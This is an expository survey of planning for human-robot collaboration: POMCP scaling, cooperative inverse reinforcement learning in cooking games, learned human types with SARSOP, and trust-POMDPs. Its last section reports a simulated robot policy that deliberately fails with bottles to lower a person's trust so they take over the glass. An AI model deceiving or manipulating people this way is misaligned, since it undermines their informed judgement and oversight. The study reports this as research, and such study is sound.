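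POMCP needs more simulations as the number of actions grows. *Missingness-MDPs* gave it 1,000 simulations per decision. An assistant with 1,000 possible questions would use all of those simulations trying each question once, so its search tree would never get past the first answer. Liang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Think Fast and Far*, say that planners that try every action in this way tend to do badly when they must look more than about 15 steps ahead. Their alternative samples actions from a reference policy and penalizes plans that stray far from it. It outperformed POMCP on robot tasks requiring hundreds or thousands of steps, but the solution it approaches is optimal only for the penalized problem, so a poor reference policy can limit its performance. Kim and Kurniawati (2025), in *Partially Observable Reference Policy Programming*, reduce this dependence by repeatedly replacing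 the reference with the improved policy.

More simulations are the usual remedy for noisy estimates, too. *Scalable Rao-Blackwellized Online Planning for High-Dimensional POMDPs* (2026) points out that when a belief covers many variables, simulated returns vary so much that reliable long-range planning needs far more simulations. Zhou and colleagues give an example of a search that stopped too soon. They modified POMCP to plan for goals written in temporal logic, and gave a robot on a 50 × 50 grid two tasks. The first was to reach a goal at least once without entering a trap, and the second was to keep returning to the goal while avoiding traps. Any policy that achieves the second also achieves the first, so the best possible success probability for the first is at least as high. Yet the planner's policy for the first succeeded with probability 0.334, and its policy for the second with probability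 0.530. Zhou and colleagues attribute the reversal to their encoding of the tasks, which gives the first 7,500 states and the second 5,000, so the first needs more simulations and a deeper search.

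## Cooking with an unknown recipe: cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Someone who knows that a machine is trying to help may not keep to the fixed policy that an assistance POMDP requires. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a person makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ.

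Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a person working alone would make two staples. If the robot concludes that she prefers staples and makes 90 more, the total is 92 × 0.51, or about 46.9. If she instead makes one of each, she gives up 0.02 but shows the robot that she values the two almost equally. If the robot responds with 50 of each, the total is 51.

Her best choice depends on how the robot would respond. If it were going to make 50 of each regardless, she should make two staples after all. In a POMDP, the probability of an observation may depend only on the state and the agent's latest action. Here the state and the robot's current action (watching) are the same in both cases, but she acts differently because the robot's later plan is different. Nobody can write down her policy before planning starts, because it depends on the plan that the planner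 is still choosing. Hadfield-Menell adds in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that the robot now has to consider how its actions affect her future behaviour other than by changing the visible world, for example by changing what she thinks it has learned.

Malik and colleagues study this problem with a cooking task. A person wants either a sandwich (two slices of bread and one portion of meat) or tomato soup (one slice of bread, one portion of meat and two tomatoes), and cannot tell the robot which. The recipe the person wants is the hidden parameter θ. At each turn, the person and the robot each prepare one unit of an ingredient or do nothing. Both receive a reward of 1 if they make the right meal and 0 otherwise.

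### One planner for two players

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce such a game to an ordinary POMDP by imagining a coordinator who plans for both players. The coordinator sees everything both players can see, but not θ. At each step it chooses an action for the robot and a decision rule for the person, a table with one action for every possible θ. The person finds her own θ in the table and takes the action listed for it.

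A decision rule might be "make a tomato if you want soup, and wait if you want a sandwich". If she then makes a tomato, the coordinator knows that she wants soup. When she takes action a under a decision rule δ, the belief update sets b(θ) to zero for every θ with δ(θ) ≠ a and rescales the rest.

The states of this POMDP are the pairs (x, θ), as in an assistance POMDP, and its best policy gives the best pair of policies for the original game. The robot can therefore act optimally by tracking only the visible state and its belief about θ. In a decentralized POMDP, a general cooperative game where the players see different things, the planner also has to consider each player's whole history of private observations, and general algorithms take doubly exponential time. The kitchen is easier because the only private information is θ, which the person learns once at the start.

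The drawback is the number of actions. There are |A_H|^|Θ| decision rules, where A_H and A_R are the sets of actions available to the person and the robot, so the coordinator chooses among

|A_H|^|Θ| × |A_R|

combinations. With five actions each and four recipes, that is 5⁴ × 5 = 3,125 actions, compared with five if the person were part of the environment. With ten recipes it is about 49 million.

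The reduction also assumes that the two players can agree on a joint policy before the person learns θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow such a policy, but they suggest that the solutions could help train people to teach better.

### Letting the person work out her own reply

Many decision rules are useless. One tells a person who wants soup to add a second portion of meat, which ruins the soup whatever the robot does. Malik and colleagues avoid constructing such rules. Because the person knows θ, her best action is determined once the robot's plan is fixed.

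Suppose the robot's conditional plan starts with action aᴿ, and let αₐ be the α-vector of the sub-plan that follows the person's action a. The discounted value of taking action a, for a person with parameter θ, is then γ × Q(x, θ, a), where

Q(x, θ, a) = Σₓ′ T(x, a, aᴿ, x′) αₐ(x′, θ)

If the coordinator combines this robot plan with a decision rule δ, the value in state (x, θ) is R(x, θ) + γ Q(x, θ, δ(θ)). (In the kitchen the reward depends only on the food and the recipe.) Only one line of the table appears in this expression. The instruction for people who want soup makes no difference when the person wants a sandwich. A solver can therefore fill in the best table one line at a time:

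α(x, θ) = R(x, θ) + γ max over a of Q(x, θ, a)

This is the modified backup. In every state, its vector is at least as high as the vector for any other decision rule combined with the same robot plan. That makes it at least as good at every belief, so the modified backup avoids creating alternatives that an ordinary solver would eventually prune.

Malik and colleagues prove that value iteration with this backup still finds an optimal policy and that the backup reduces the time and memory for each step by a factor on the order of |A_H|^|Θ|, which is 625 in the example above. One backup now produces at most |A_R| × |Γ|^|A_H| candidate plans. Adding a recipe makes each vector longer but no longer multiplies the number of actions. The number of actions the person can take is still in the exponent, because those actions are the robot's observations.

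### A person who makes mistakes

The same calculation works for a person who doesn't always choose the best action. Malik and colleagues replace the maximum with an average:

α(x, θ) = R(x, θ) + γ Σₐ πᴴ(a) Q(x, θ, a)

Here πᴴ can be any rule that turns the Q-values into probabilities. A Boltzmann-rational person, for example, uses Q(x, θ, a) as the value of action a. Her mistakes now also depend on the robot's plan, because the plan determines how much reward each mistake would lose.

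The optimality proof covers only a person who never errs, and it fails for the Boltzmann version if the solver prunes as usual. Suppose the right ingredient leads to a value of 1 and the wrong one to 0, with no discounting. If β is 5, the person picks the wrong ingredient 0.7% of the time and the average value is 0.993. If the robot also has a sub-plan that saves half the meal's value after a mistake, the mistake loses less value, so in this model the person makes it 7.6% of the time and the average falls to 0.962. The solver prunes the sub-plan worth 0 because the one worth 0.5 is better, and so it misses the plan with the higher average. That may not matter much, since few people would want a robot that lets a mistake ruin the meal just to make them more careful.

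In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) had already solved small games with a Boltzmann-rational person by a different method. They compute a value Q for each combination of visible state, robot belief, pair of actions and θ. The person sees the robot's action and then uses Q to choose her own. Her choices are pedagogic because Q includes their effect on the robot's later belief. When the robot updates that belief by Bayes' rule, it uses the probabilities that Q gives to her possible actions, which makes it pragmatic.

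This makes the calculation circular. The value of an action depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on which people would choose it. Each backup therefore has to find a fixed point where her choices and the robot's interpretation are consistent. Fisac and colleagues do this by working backwards from the end of the game over a grid of beliefs.

Such a grid grows quickly with the number of recipes. If each probability is a multiple of 0.1, there are 286 possible beliefs over four recipes and 92,378 over ten, and the solver needs all of them for every visible state. The modified backup avoids both the grid and the fixed point because it compares complete robot plans, which already specify how the robot will respond to anything the person does.

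Fisac and colleagues point out that there may be more than one fixed point. Suppose a person can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. The blue button would naturally mean the blue object, but the opposite convention works equally well if both players expect it. They suggest that people often settle on whichever convention stands out, and that robots will need to take this into account.

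Some conventions are worse than others. Suppose the right object is worth 1, the wrong one 0, and a purple object 0.6 to everyone. If the robot always hands over the purple object, the person has no reason to prefer either button. If she presses at random, the robot learns nothing and does better by handing over the purple object than by guessing, which earns 0.5 on average. Neither can improve alone, although together they could earn 1. Hadfield-Menell proves with a different example that two policies can be best responses to each other without earning the highest possible reward. For a rational person, the exact modified backup avoids this problem because the plans it evaluates include handing over whichever colour she asks for.

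### The trouble with separate choices in PBVI

Malik and colleagues also adapted two approximate solvers, PBVI and POMCP. The PBVI version raises a difficulty. At a single belief, ordinary PBVI chooses the best sub-plan after each observation separately, which works because the probability of an observation doesn't depend on what the agent would do afterwards. In the kitchen, though, the observations are the person's actions, and she chooses an action by comparing what the robot would do after each, so changing the robot's response to a tomato may change how often she makes bread.

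The backup formula that Malik and colleagues give for PBVI nevertheless chooses a vector separately for each of the person's actions, and calculates each action's probability as if the same vector would have followed every other action too. This can count the same person twice. Suppose a snack worth 1 needs one slice of bread and one portion of meat. The person prepares one of them now, the robot prepares one next, and there is no discounting. If the robot were going to add the same ingredient whatever she did, she would prepare the other one. The formula pairs her bread with the robot's meat and her meat with the robot's bread, gives both of her actions a probability of 1, and adds the results, so it values the snack at 2.

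Malik and colleagues state the same error bound for their version as for ordinary PBVI. In the snack example there is only one recipe, so a few sampled beliefs cover every situation and the bound is zero, yet the formula's value is off by 1. The formula can also give values that are too low. In the example with blue and red buttons and no purple object, the buttons are equally good if the response is the same after either one. A Boltzmann-rational person would then press at random, and the formula would give 0.5, although the players could earn close to 1 if β is high.

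Read literally, the pseudocode in the paper's appendix instead takes one old vector at a time and uses it after every action the person might take. This avoids double counting, but the resulting plan ignores what she has just done. The robot can still respond when it updates its belief and looks up a new vector, but the planner's values don't account for that response.

A correct backup has to choose the sub-plans together, because her reply depends on all of them. With 100 vectors and five human actions, there are 100⁵, or ten billion, ways to assign vectors to actions at each sampled belief. If her actions are pure signals, like the buttons, the solver has to select up to |A_H| vectors so that as many values of θ as possible have a good vector among them. This includes the maximum coverage problem, which is NP-hard, so no fast method is likely to work in every case.

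A faster approximation is to fix her replies, choose the best sub-plan after each action, recalculate her replies and repeat. If she is rational, the value never falls, but the process can stop at a poor convention, such as always handing over the purple object. If the solver finds the best complete plan at every sampled belief, the usual PBVI bound holds for a rational person, because the game with such a person is equivalent to the coordinator's POMDP.

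### Learning her replies during a POMCP search

The adapted version of POMCP estimates the person's replies as the search proceeds. Each simulation chooses the robot's action as usual. It then uses πᴴ to choose the person's action, based on the average returns her actions have earned under the sampled recipe, plus an exploration bonus. With five actions each and four recipes, the search needs 100 averages at each node, one for each combination of robot action, recipe and human action. Ordinary POMCP on the coordinator's problem would have to try 3,125 actions at each node.

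Malik and colleagues state that the value estimates converge to the optimum if the search explores enough. They argue that the estimates of the person's Q-values eventually become correct, after which the problem is an ordinary POMDP. However, her correct Q-values depend on the robot's policy, which depends on hers. With the purple object, several sets of Q-values are consistent in this way, and they don't explain in the proof why the search would settle on the best one.

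### How much larger a kitchen the solvers can handle

Malik and colleagues tested their methods with different numbers of recipes and ingredients. The robot's initial belief gave each recipe equal probability. For exact value iteration, they used two ingredients, so each player had three possible actions, including doing nothing.

| Recipes | Decision rules | Standard backup | Modified backup |
|---|---|---|---|
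| 2 | 9 | 4.4 s | 0.071 s |
| 3 | 27 | 394.5 s | 0.111 s |
| 4 | 81 | out of memory | 0.158 s |
| 5 | 243 | out of memory | 0.219 s |
| 6 | 729 | out of memory | 0.307 s |

With three recipes, the modified backup was about 3,500 times as fast, a much larger speedup than you would expect from the 27 decision rules alone. The speedup compounds because each backup works on the output of the previous one. With four recipes, the standard method used up the computer's 16 GB of memory.

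Adding ingredients was harder for both methods, as expected, since the person's actions are still in the exponent. With three ingredients, the standard backup had not finished after two hours, while the modified one took five seconds.

For PBVI, Malik and colleagues compared the values each version reached in an hour. Both reached the maximum of 0.9025 with three and four ingredients. The adapted version also reached it with five, six and seven, whereas the standard version scored 0 with five. When they varied the number of recipes instead, the adapted version scored 0.679 with four recipes and the standard version 0.451. The maximum equals 0.95², the value of a meal finished after two discounted steps if γ were 0.95. On that assumption, the four-recipe scores correspond to success rates of about 75% and 50%. These results show that the adapted program found useful policies, but they don't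 establish whether its backup was correct.

The POMCP tests also included FV-POMCP, a tree search designed for teams whose members can see one another's actions. With two recipes, ordinary POMCP did poorly once there were more than four ingredients, and with six or seven only the adapted version solved the problem in 30,000 simulations. With four recipes and four ingredients, the average values after 30,000 simulations were:

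- 0.631 ± 0.221 for the adapted version
- 0.511 ± 0.124 for FV-POMCP
- 0.429 ± 0.183 for ordinary POMCP

These ranges overlap, so this comparison is much less decisive than the exact one. Ordinary POMCP is at a disadvantage here because 30,000 simulations allow an average of fewer than ten for each of the 3,125 actions at the root.

Malik and colleagues repeated the comparison on a version of Rock Sample in which a person and a rover take turns driving. The person knows how valuable each type of rock is and can reveal this only through her choice of route. Each action is a whole path, so the number of actions grows quickly with the length of the path. POMCP and FV-POMCP ran out of memory almost immediately if the rover could take more than one step per turn. On a 5 × 5 grid with four rocks, the adapted version found the optimal policy within two hours when the person and the rover could each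 take two steps per turn, which is still slow for such a small problem.

### Waiting as a way of saying "sandwich"

After solving these games, Malik and colleagues looked at what the person and the robot did in the solutions. In the game with a sandwich and a soup, the robot begins by preparing meat, which both recipes need. In the same turn, a person who wants soup makes a tomato, while a person who wants a sandwich does nothing, even though she could have made bread. This difference immediately shows the robot which meal she wants. The soup then still needs one slice of bread and one more tomato, and the sandwich needs two slices of bread, so the two players can finish either meal in the next turn by preparing one item each.

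In the comparison with ordinary IRL, the person acts as if she were cooking alone and picks at random among the ingredients in her recipe. She makes bread a third of the time if she wants soup and half the time if she wants a sandwich, so seeing bread raises the robot's estimate of the probability that she wants a sandwich only from 0.5 to 0.6. Preparing a tomato next would ruin a sandwich, but without it the soup won't be ready after two turns. Across games with different numbers of recipes, the IRL pair failed up to half the time, while the optimal CIRL pair always made the right meal.

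Malik and colleagues describe the wait as pure signalling, but the robot doesn't need a signal in this example. It could always prepare meat and then bread, whatever the person did. If she wanted soup, she would make two tomatoes, and if she wanted a sandwich, she would make one slice of bread and wait once. Either meal would be ready in two turns. This works because she knows the robot's plan and can leave the meat and one slice of bread to it.

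A similar example from Fisac and colleagues makes a better case for signalling. The person wants either soup, which needs puréed tomatoes and no spinach, or salad, which needs chopped tomatoes and chopped spinach. Both also need toasted bread. Only the robot can purée tomatoes, and puréeing them ruins the salad, so no fixed routine works for both meals. The robot initially believes, wrongly, that the person wants salad. In the second turn she waits. A person who wanted salad would have added spinach then, so the pragmatic robot infers that she wants soup and helps her make it. A robot using ordinary IRL sees the same actions but doesn't infer the right recipe.

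With four recipes that were equally likely at the start, Fisac and colleagues found the following success rates:

| Person's reliability | Ordinary IRL | CIRL |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

Teaching helps very little when the person's actions are close to random. At β = 5, it more than doubles the success rate, making it higher than that of a perfectly rational person who doesn't teach.

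### Whether the teacher or the learner matters more

Fisac and colleagues changed both players at once, so their figures don't show whether success depends more on the person's teaching or on the robot's interpretation. Malik and colleagues separated these effects by pairing different simulated people with different robots, using three ingredients and four recipes. The table gives the share of games in which each pair made the right meal. "Noisy" means Boltzmann-rational.

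| Simulated person | CIRL robot, rational model | CIRL robot, noisy model | IRL robot, rational model | IRL robot, noisy model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches, rational | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Teaches, noisy | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Doesn't teach, rational | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Doesn't teach, noisy | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

The person's behaviour matters much more than the robot's training. When the person teaches, an IRL robot that expects a rational person does as well as either CIRL robot. When a noisy person doesn't teach, every robot succeeds less than half the time, and an IRL robot does best. Malik and colleagues conclude that pedagogic behaviour makes the team more robust to human error. Their results also suggest that the robot gains little from solving the full game in this kitchen, although the soup and salad example shows that pragmatic interpretation can decide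 the outcome in a particular case. In a further test with 20 kinds of simulated people, including some who liked waiting for its own sake, teams again did much better when the person taught.

An experiment in robot navigation supports the same conclusion. A person guides a robot along a path on a grid, and the robot uses IRL to infer which places she values. Hadfield-Menell reports the average regret, the reward the robot loses because it doesn't know θ. When the person chose the path to inform the robot instead of to collect as much reward as possible, average regret fell from 11.3 to 0.2 for rewards with three features and from 16.1 to 4.3 for rewards with ten. The robot used the same learning algorithm in both cases.

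In the same task, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that teaching worked best when the robot expected the person to make a moderate amount of error. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from the person's path, while one that expects perfect behaviour predicts the same path for many different rewards, so the person can't show it which reward is right.

### Twelve people and an unseen belief

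Malik and colleagues ran a pilot study to see whether real people teach the robot. It had 12 participants aged 18 to 25; ten were men, and ten had a technical background. Each participant played a two-turn cooking game on a screen with a CIRL robot and an IRL robot, once each with two, three, four and five recipes. The robot moved first in each turn, and the participant saw its move before choosing their own.

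Overall, the CIRL robot's advantage in success rate was only marginally significant (p = 0.08). The robots did about equally well with two to four recipes, but the CIRL robot did significantly better with five. Ten of the 12 participants preferred it, and nine found it easier to work with. Many participants said they had behaved much the same way with both robots. One said she chose ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible, which is what the theory predicts a teacher will do.

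The result for five recipes comes from only 12 games with each robot. The experimenters also told participants which robot was a "student" that expected to be taught and which was an "observer", and these labels may have affected both the ratings and the play. Teaching is easy in a two-turn game because there is little to plan. Malik and colleagues wanted to include longer games, but only POMCP could solve them, and they couldn't be sure its solutions would be equally good for both robots. The main text's description of the study as "very preliminary" is more accurate than the appendix's claim of strong evidence that CIRL works better in practice.

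To teach, the person also needs some idea of what the robot currently believes. Fisac and colleagues assume that she can work this out, and treat any errors as noise in her choices. In *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Li, Shi and colleagues drop this assumption. Their simulated person uses a set of particles to estimate the robot's belief from its actions. In kitchens with up to ten recipes and six ingredients, their method earned more reward on average than two versions of the method from Malik and colleagues, and its advantage was clearest in the larger kitchens.

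The simulated person differed between methods in this comparison. If a method had a value function for both players' joint actions, the person used it to choose her actions, and otherwise she ignored the robot's actions. Part of the difference between methods may therefore come from the person, as in the earlier experiments. Li and colleagues also found that, although the sandwich takes only two turns, the person's estimate of the robot's belief took about 80 steps to become accurate at β = 10 and about 260 at β = 1, and never settled at β = 0.5.

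## Robots that infer a coworker's type: SARSOP with learned human rewards

The researchers wrote the list of recipes for the cooking games themselves. Most jobs come with no such list, so a robot needs another source of hypotheses about what its coworkers want. Nikolaidis, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient Model Learning from Joint-Action Demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, learn these hypotheses from demonstrations. They group the demonstrations into human types and use inverse reinforcement learning to find a reward function for each type. They then model the task as a mixed-observability MDP (MOMDP) in which a new coworker's type is the hidden state, and use SARSOP to compute a plan in advance.

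A person refinishes the sides of a box with a brush while an industrial robot holds the box and can shift or tilt it. The robot is most useful if it brings the box to a comfortable position without waiting for instructions.

### From demonstrations to types

Fifteen people provided demonstrations by specifying both their own actions and the robot's. The clustering algorithm represents each type by a table with the probability of every action after every other action. It starts with random tables and repeats two steps until the groups stop changing:

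1. Assign each demonstration to the type whose table gives it the highest probability.
2. Recompute each type's table by counting how often one action follows another in its demonstrations.

Nikolaidis and colleagues ran the algorithm with different numbers of types and chose the number beyond which adding another type barely reduced the variation within types.

*Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues, 2014) shows what the tables capture with a simpler task, in which a person places three screws and a robot drills them. Some people want the robot to drill each screw as soon as it is in place, so their table gives drilling a probability of 1 after each placement. Others want all three screws in place first. For them, the robot waits after two of the three placements, so their table gives waiting a probability of 2/3 and drilling 1/3. Counting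 only the robot's responses to placements, a demonstration with immediate drilling has a probability of 1 under the first table and (1/3)³, or about 0.04, under the second. The algorithm found these two types in demonstrations from 18 people, and its assignments matched an expert's labels 96.5% of the time.

A planner also needs a reward function for each type. Nikolaidis and colleagues use an algorithm by Abbeel and Ng, which describes every state by a list of features φ(s) and summarizes a policy π by the discounted feature totals it is expected to collect:

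μ(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ)]

The algorithm starts with a random policy. In each round, it finds the mixture of its existing policies whose feature totals come closest to those in the demonstrations. The remaining difference determines new weights w, which give more reward to features that the mixture collects too rarely. The algorithm then computes the best policy for the reward w · φ(s) and adds it to the collection. It repeats these steps until the difference is small, which produces a reward that leads to behaviour similar to the demonstrations.

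### From a belief to a movement

Clustering the box demonstrations produced four types, which differ in whether the box goes to the left or the right and whether the robot tilts and lowers it. The robot can see the box's position and tilt, which have 726 possible combinations, so the model has 4 × 726 = 2,904 states. The robot observes the person's hand movements through a motion-capture system. The learned rewards determine what the robot does for each type, but how quickly it recognizes the type depends on the observation probabilities, which Nikolaidis and colleagues chose by hand.

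If the type is fixed and the hand movements depend only on the type, the belief update is

b′(type) ∝ P(movement | type) × b(type)

Suppose that a person who wants the box on the left moves their hand left with probability 0.6, right with probability 0.2, and otherwise keeps it still. For a person who wants it on the right, the first two numbers are reversed. (These numbers and the vectors below are only illustrative.) The robot starts with a belief of 0.25 in each type. If the hand moves right, the belief in each left type becomes

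0.2 × 0.25 / (2 × 0.2 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.6 × 0.25) = 0.125

and the belief in each right type becomes 0.375.

Now suppose SARSOP has stored three α-vectors for the box's current position, with the two left types listed first:

- Move left: (8, 8, −12, −12)
- Move right: (−12, −12, 8, 8)
- Wait and watch: (4, 4, 4, 4)

The robot takes the dot product of each vector with its belief and carries out the first action of the best plan.

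| Latest hand movement | Belief in each left type | Belief in each right type | Move left | Move right | Wait | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2 | −2 | 4 | wait |
| Right | 0.125 | 0.375 | −7 | 3 | 4 | wait |
| Left | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2 | −2 | 4 | wait |
| Left | 0.375 | 0.125 | 3 | −7 | 4 | wait |
| Left | 0.45 | 0.05 | 6 | −10 | 4 | move left |

The robot moves the box once it is more than 80% sure of the side, even though it has learned nothing about the tilt, because both left types want the same first move. The 2014 paper describes a similar run with a real robot. The worker first walked to the right, and the robot kept still. When the worker moved to the left, the robot brought the box over and rotated it.

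Nikolaidis and colleagues don't report lookup times, but each lookup takes little computation. In the MOMDP form, each vector has only four entries, one for each type. Even with 1,000 vectors for the current position, choosing an action takes 4,000 multiplications and a similar number of additions and comparisons, which an ordinary processor can do in well under a millisecond.

### Thirty-six people and a box

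The main experiment had 36 participants, none of whom had provided demonstrations. Each participant worked with the robot in three conditions:

- In the manual condition, the participant told the robot aloud how to move.
- In the expert condition, the robot planned with types and rewards that an expert had written after watching the demonstrations. The expert adjusted the rewards until the robot's behaviour was satisfactory.
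- In the learned condition, the robot planned with the types and rewards from the algorithms.

The analysis covers 30 people. Nikolaidis and colleagues excluded two others who had left part of the survey blank, and removed four more at random so that each order of conditions had the same number of participants. The table shows average times in seconds, with standard deviations.

| Condition | Time to finish | Time the person was idle |
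|---|---|---|
| Manual | 107.4 ± 33.0 | 89.8 ± 33.7 |
| Expert | 111.4 ± 8.9 | 92.9 ± 7.7 |
| Learned | 102.8 ± 8.3 | 85.2 ± 8.3 |

The average times did not differ significantly, though times varied much less when the robot moved by itself. In both automatic conditions, participants agreed more strongly that the robot anticipated their actions than they did in the manual one (p < 0.01). They also found the robot more responsive with the learned rewards than with the expert's (p = 0.01). Nikolaidis and colleagues attribute this to the clustering, which used whole sequences of actions, while the expert had grouped people only by where they ended up.

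Each participant worked from four positions, and a later analysis found that the best condition depended on the position. At the far left, a few simple movements were enough, and giving commands was faster than the learned policy. At the far right and one middle position (the paper is inconsistent about which), some people struggled to work out how to move the box, and the learned policy was faster. One participant said she had to think about how to rotate the box by command. Several others preferred to be in control, and people who finished quickly in the manual condition tended to like it more (r = −0.58).

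This experiment shows that learned rewards can replace an expert's hand-written ones, at least for this job. It is weaker evidence for the value of planning under uncertainty, because both automatic conditions used the same kind of planner. A robot that acted on the most likely type might have done as well. The experimenters also told participants where to stand, which largely determined where they wanted the box, so few are likely to have had a preference outside the four types.

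### A person outside every type

Clustering makes the problem small enough for an offline solver. If the robot instead had to learn ten separate reward weights, each with five possible values, there would be 5¹⁰, or almost ten million, possible reward functions, and every α-vector would need an entry for each. Clustering also reduces the data the robot needs from a new coworker, because it only has to distinguish four types rather than learn a whole reward function.

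The drawback is that the robot assigns everyone to these types, including people who fit none of them. Suppose a worker wants the box to stay in the middle and moves their hand left 40% of the time, right 40% of the time, and otherwise not at all. In the example above, the robot acts as soon as one direction leads by two movements. This takes five observations on average, after which the robot is 90% sure of a side and moves the box away from the middle. The types' probabilities must add up to 1, so the belief cannot represent the possibility that all of them are wrong.

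*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) explains why comparing each type's predictions with the worker's actions generally isn't enough to detect the problem. A robot that considers several types possible predicts the average of their action probabilities, weighted by its belief in each. With equal belief in left and right, it predicts exactly the 40:40:20 pattern of the worker in the example, although no single type does. A check therefore has to consider the types and the belief together. Even perfect predictions at the start would not help the robot here, because none of its reward functions favours leaving the box in the middle.

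The 2014 paper tested a milder kind of mismatch. In simulations of the drilling task, people placed screws at random with increasing probability instead of following their usual order. The policy based on types performed as well as before, while a policy learned from one person's demonstrations got worse. But the order of the screws had not affected the clustering, so each simulated person still belonged to one of the two types.

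Nemlekar, Modi and colleagues (2021), in *Two-Stage Clustering of Human Preferences for Action Prediction in Assembly Tasks*, tried clustering on a longer job, an IKEA bookcase with 32 connections. Eighteen people completed it without instructions about the order. Clustering their individual actions worked poorly, because two people could attach the same shelves in different orders while needing the same parts from a robot. Nemlekar and colleagues therefore grouped people first by the order of the main stages, which gave three clusters, and then by how they carried out each stage. To test a method, they left out one person at a time, formed clusters from the others and predicted which parts the missing person would need next:

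- Clustering individual actions was 69.3% accurate.
- Clustering stages was 79.6% accurate.
- Clustering in both steps was 82.0% accurate.

Some of the remaining errors involved people who belonged to no cluster. Nemlekar and colleagues list four examples among the 18 participants. Other errors occurred when people who had worked identically began to differ. Imperfect predictions can still save time. In a simpler online assembly game, 52 people finished in 55.8 seconds on average with assistance and 66.9 seconds without it (p = 0.036).

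People may also change their approach partway through a job. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) introduces TALENTS, a method for choosing among learned types that allows for such changes. It was designed for a version of the cooking game Overcooked, with clusters learned from simulated players. After each of the partner's actions, TALENTS updates the weight w of every cluster in two steps:

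w̃(c) ∝ w(c) × P(action | c)^η

w′(c) = (1 − α) × w̃(c) + α / K

Here K is the number of clusters, and α is a small constant unrelated to α-vectors. With η = 1, the first step is Bayes' rule. The second step gives every cluster a small share of the total weight, so none can fall below α / K. Suppose the worker in the box example moves left ten times and then changes sides. The robot needs eleven movements to the right before it favours that side with Bayes' rule alone, but only three with α = 0.05.

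In simulated games where the partner's strategy changed halfway through, a version without the second step failed to adapt and earned less reward afterwards. In a study with 119 people, TALENTS scored higher than two other trained agents. For a partner unlike any in the training data, the method has a guarantee based on the closest known strategy. However, the update minimizes errors in predicting the partner's actions, so the guarantee does not directly cover the team's score. According to the paper, the agent can only truly generalize to people who behave like its training partners. TALENTS also acts on whichever cluster currently has the most weight, so unlike a POMDP planner, it does not compare acting now with waiting for more evidence.

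### When the robot can change the hidden variable

In the box task, the robot can learn a person's type but cannot change it. In *Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) study the person's trust in the robot, a hidden variable that the robot can affect. They use a trust-POMDP to plan how the robot clears three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. When the robot reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or step in and move the object themselves.

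| Outcome | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot drops it | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Trust is a whole number from 1 to 7. With five objects that are either on the table or gone, the model has at most 2⁵ × 7 = 224 states. Chen and colleagues learned how trust changes from 76 people who watched videos of the robot, chose whether to step in and filled in a trust questionnaire after each object. Trust generally rose after a success and stayed level or fell slightly after an intervention. The probability that a person lets the robot continue is

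1 / (1 + exp(−v)), where v = q × r_success + (1 − q) × r_failure

Here q is the person's estimate of the robot's chance of success, which depends on trust. If q rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the probability that the person lets the robot move the glass rises from 14% to 86%. For a bottle it rises only from 65% to 71%. People will therefore usually let a robot they don't trust move a bottle, and each success makes them more willing to let it move the glass. This model had more free parameters than one that ignored trust, but it fitted the data only slightly better (log-likelihood −153.4 compared with −156.4).

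SARSOP found a policy that starts with the bottles and leaves the glass until last. Chen and colleagues compared it with a policy that ignored trust and moved the most valuable objects first. The robot never dropped anything, but the participants didn't know this in advance.

| | Online videos | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 201 | 20 |
| Reduction in interventions for the can | 54% | 100% |
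| Reduction in interventions for the glass | 31% | 71% |
| p-value for the difference in reward | 0.006 | 0.004 |

The trust-POMDP earned more reward in both experiments. A fixed rule of moving the bottles first might have achieved much of that gain, but the experiments didn't include such a rule.

The prediction step in the belief update now matters, because the robot's actions can move probability from one level of trust to another. The problem is still a single-agent POMDP even though people react to what the robot has done, because the model assumes that a person's trust summarizes everything relevant about the past. Their policy is therefore fixed once their trust is part of the state.

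The robot can also benefit from lowering trust. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) added data on how people react to failures in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, bringing the total to 222 participants. They then considered a robot that drops the glass 90% of the time and can fail on purpose. Moving a bottle successfully now earned a reward of only 0.3. Under the resulting policy, the robot first reaches for the can to see whether the person steps in. If they don't, the robot infers that their trust is high and deliberately fails with the bottles, so that they will be more likely to take over when it reaches for the glass.

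If the person lets the robot try the glass, the expected reward is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (−9) = −7.8, compared with 0 if the person intervenes. Failing with all three bottles gives up at most 0.9, so, ignoring discounting, it is worthwhile if it makes the person at least 12 percentage points more likely to intervene. In 10,000 simulated runs of each policy, this one averaged −1.36, compared with −1.65 for a policy that maximized trust.

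Chen and colleagues tested deliberate failure only in simulation. Their model assumes that people do not expect the robot to deceive them, which might not hold with repeated use. Someone who realized that the robot was dropping bottles on purpose might react differently from the participants who supplied the data. *Getting to Know One Another* (2020) extends the hidden state to include what the person and the robot believe about each other's intentions and capabilities, and plans with an online solver. In its experiments, calibrating these beliefs improved team performance and trust.

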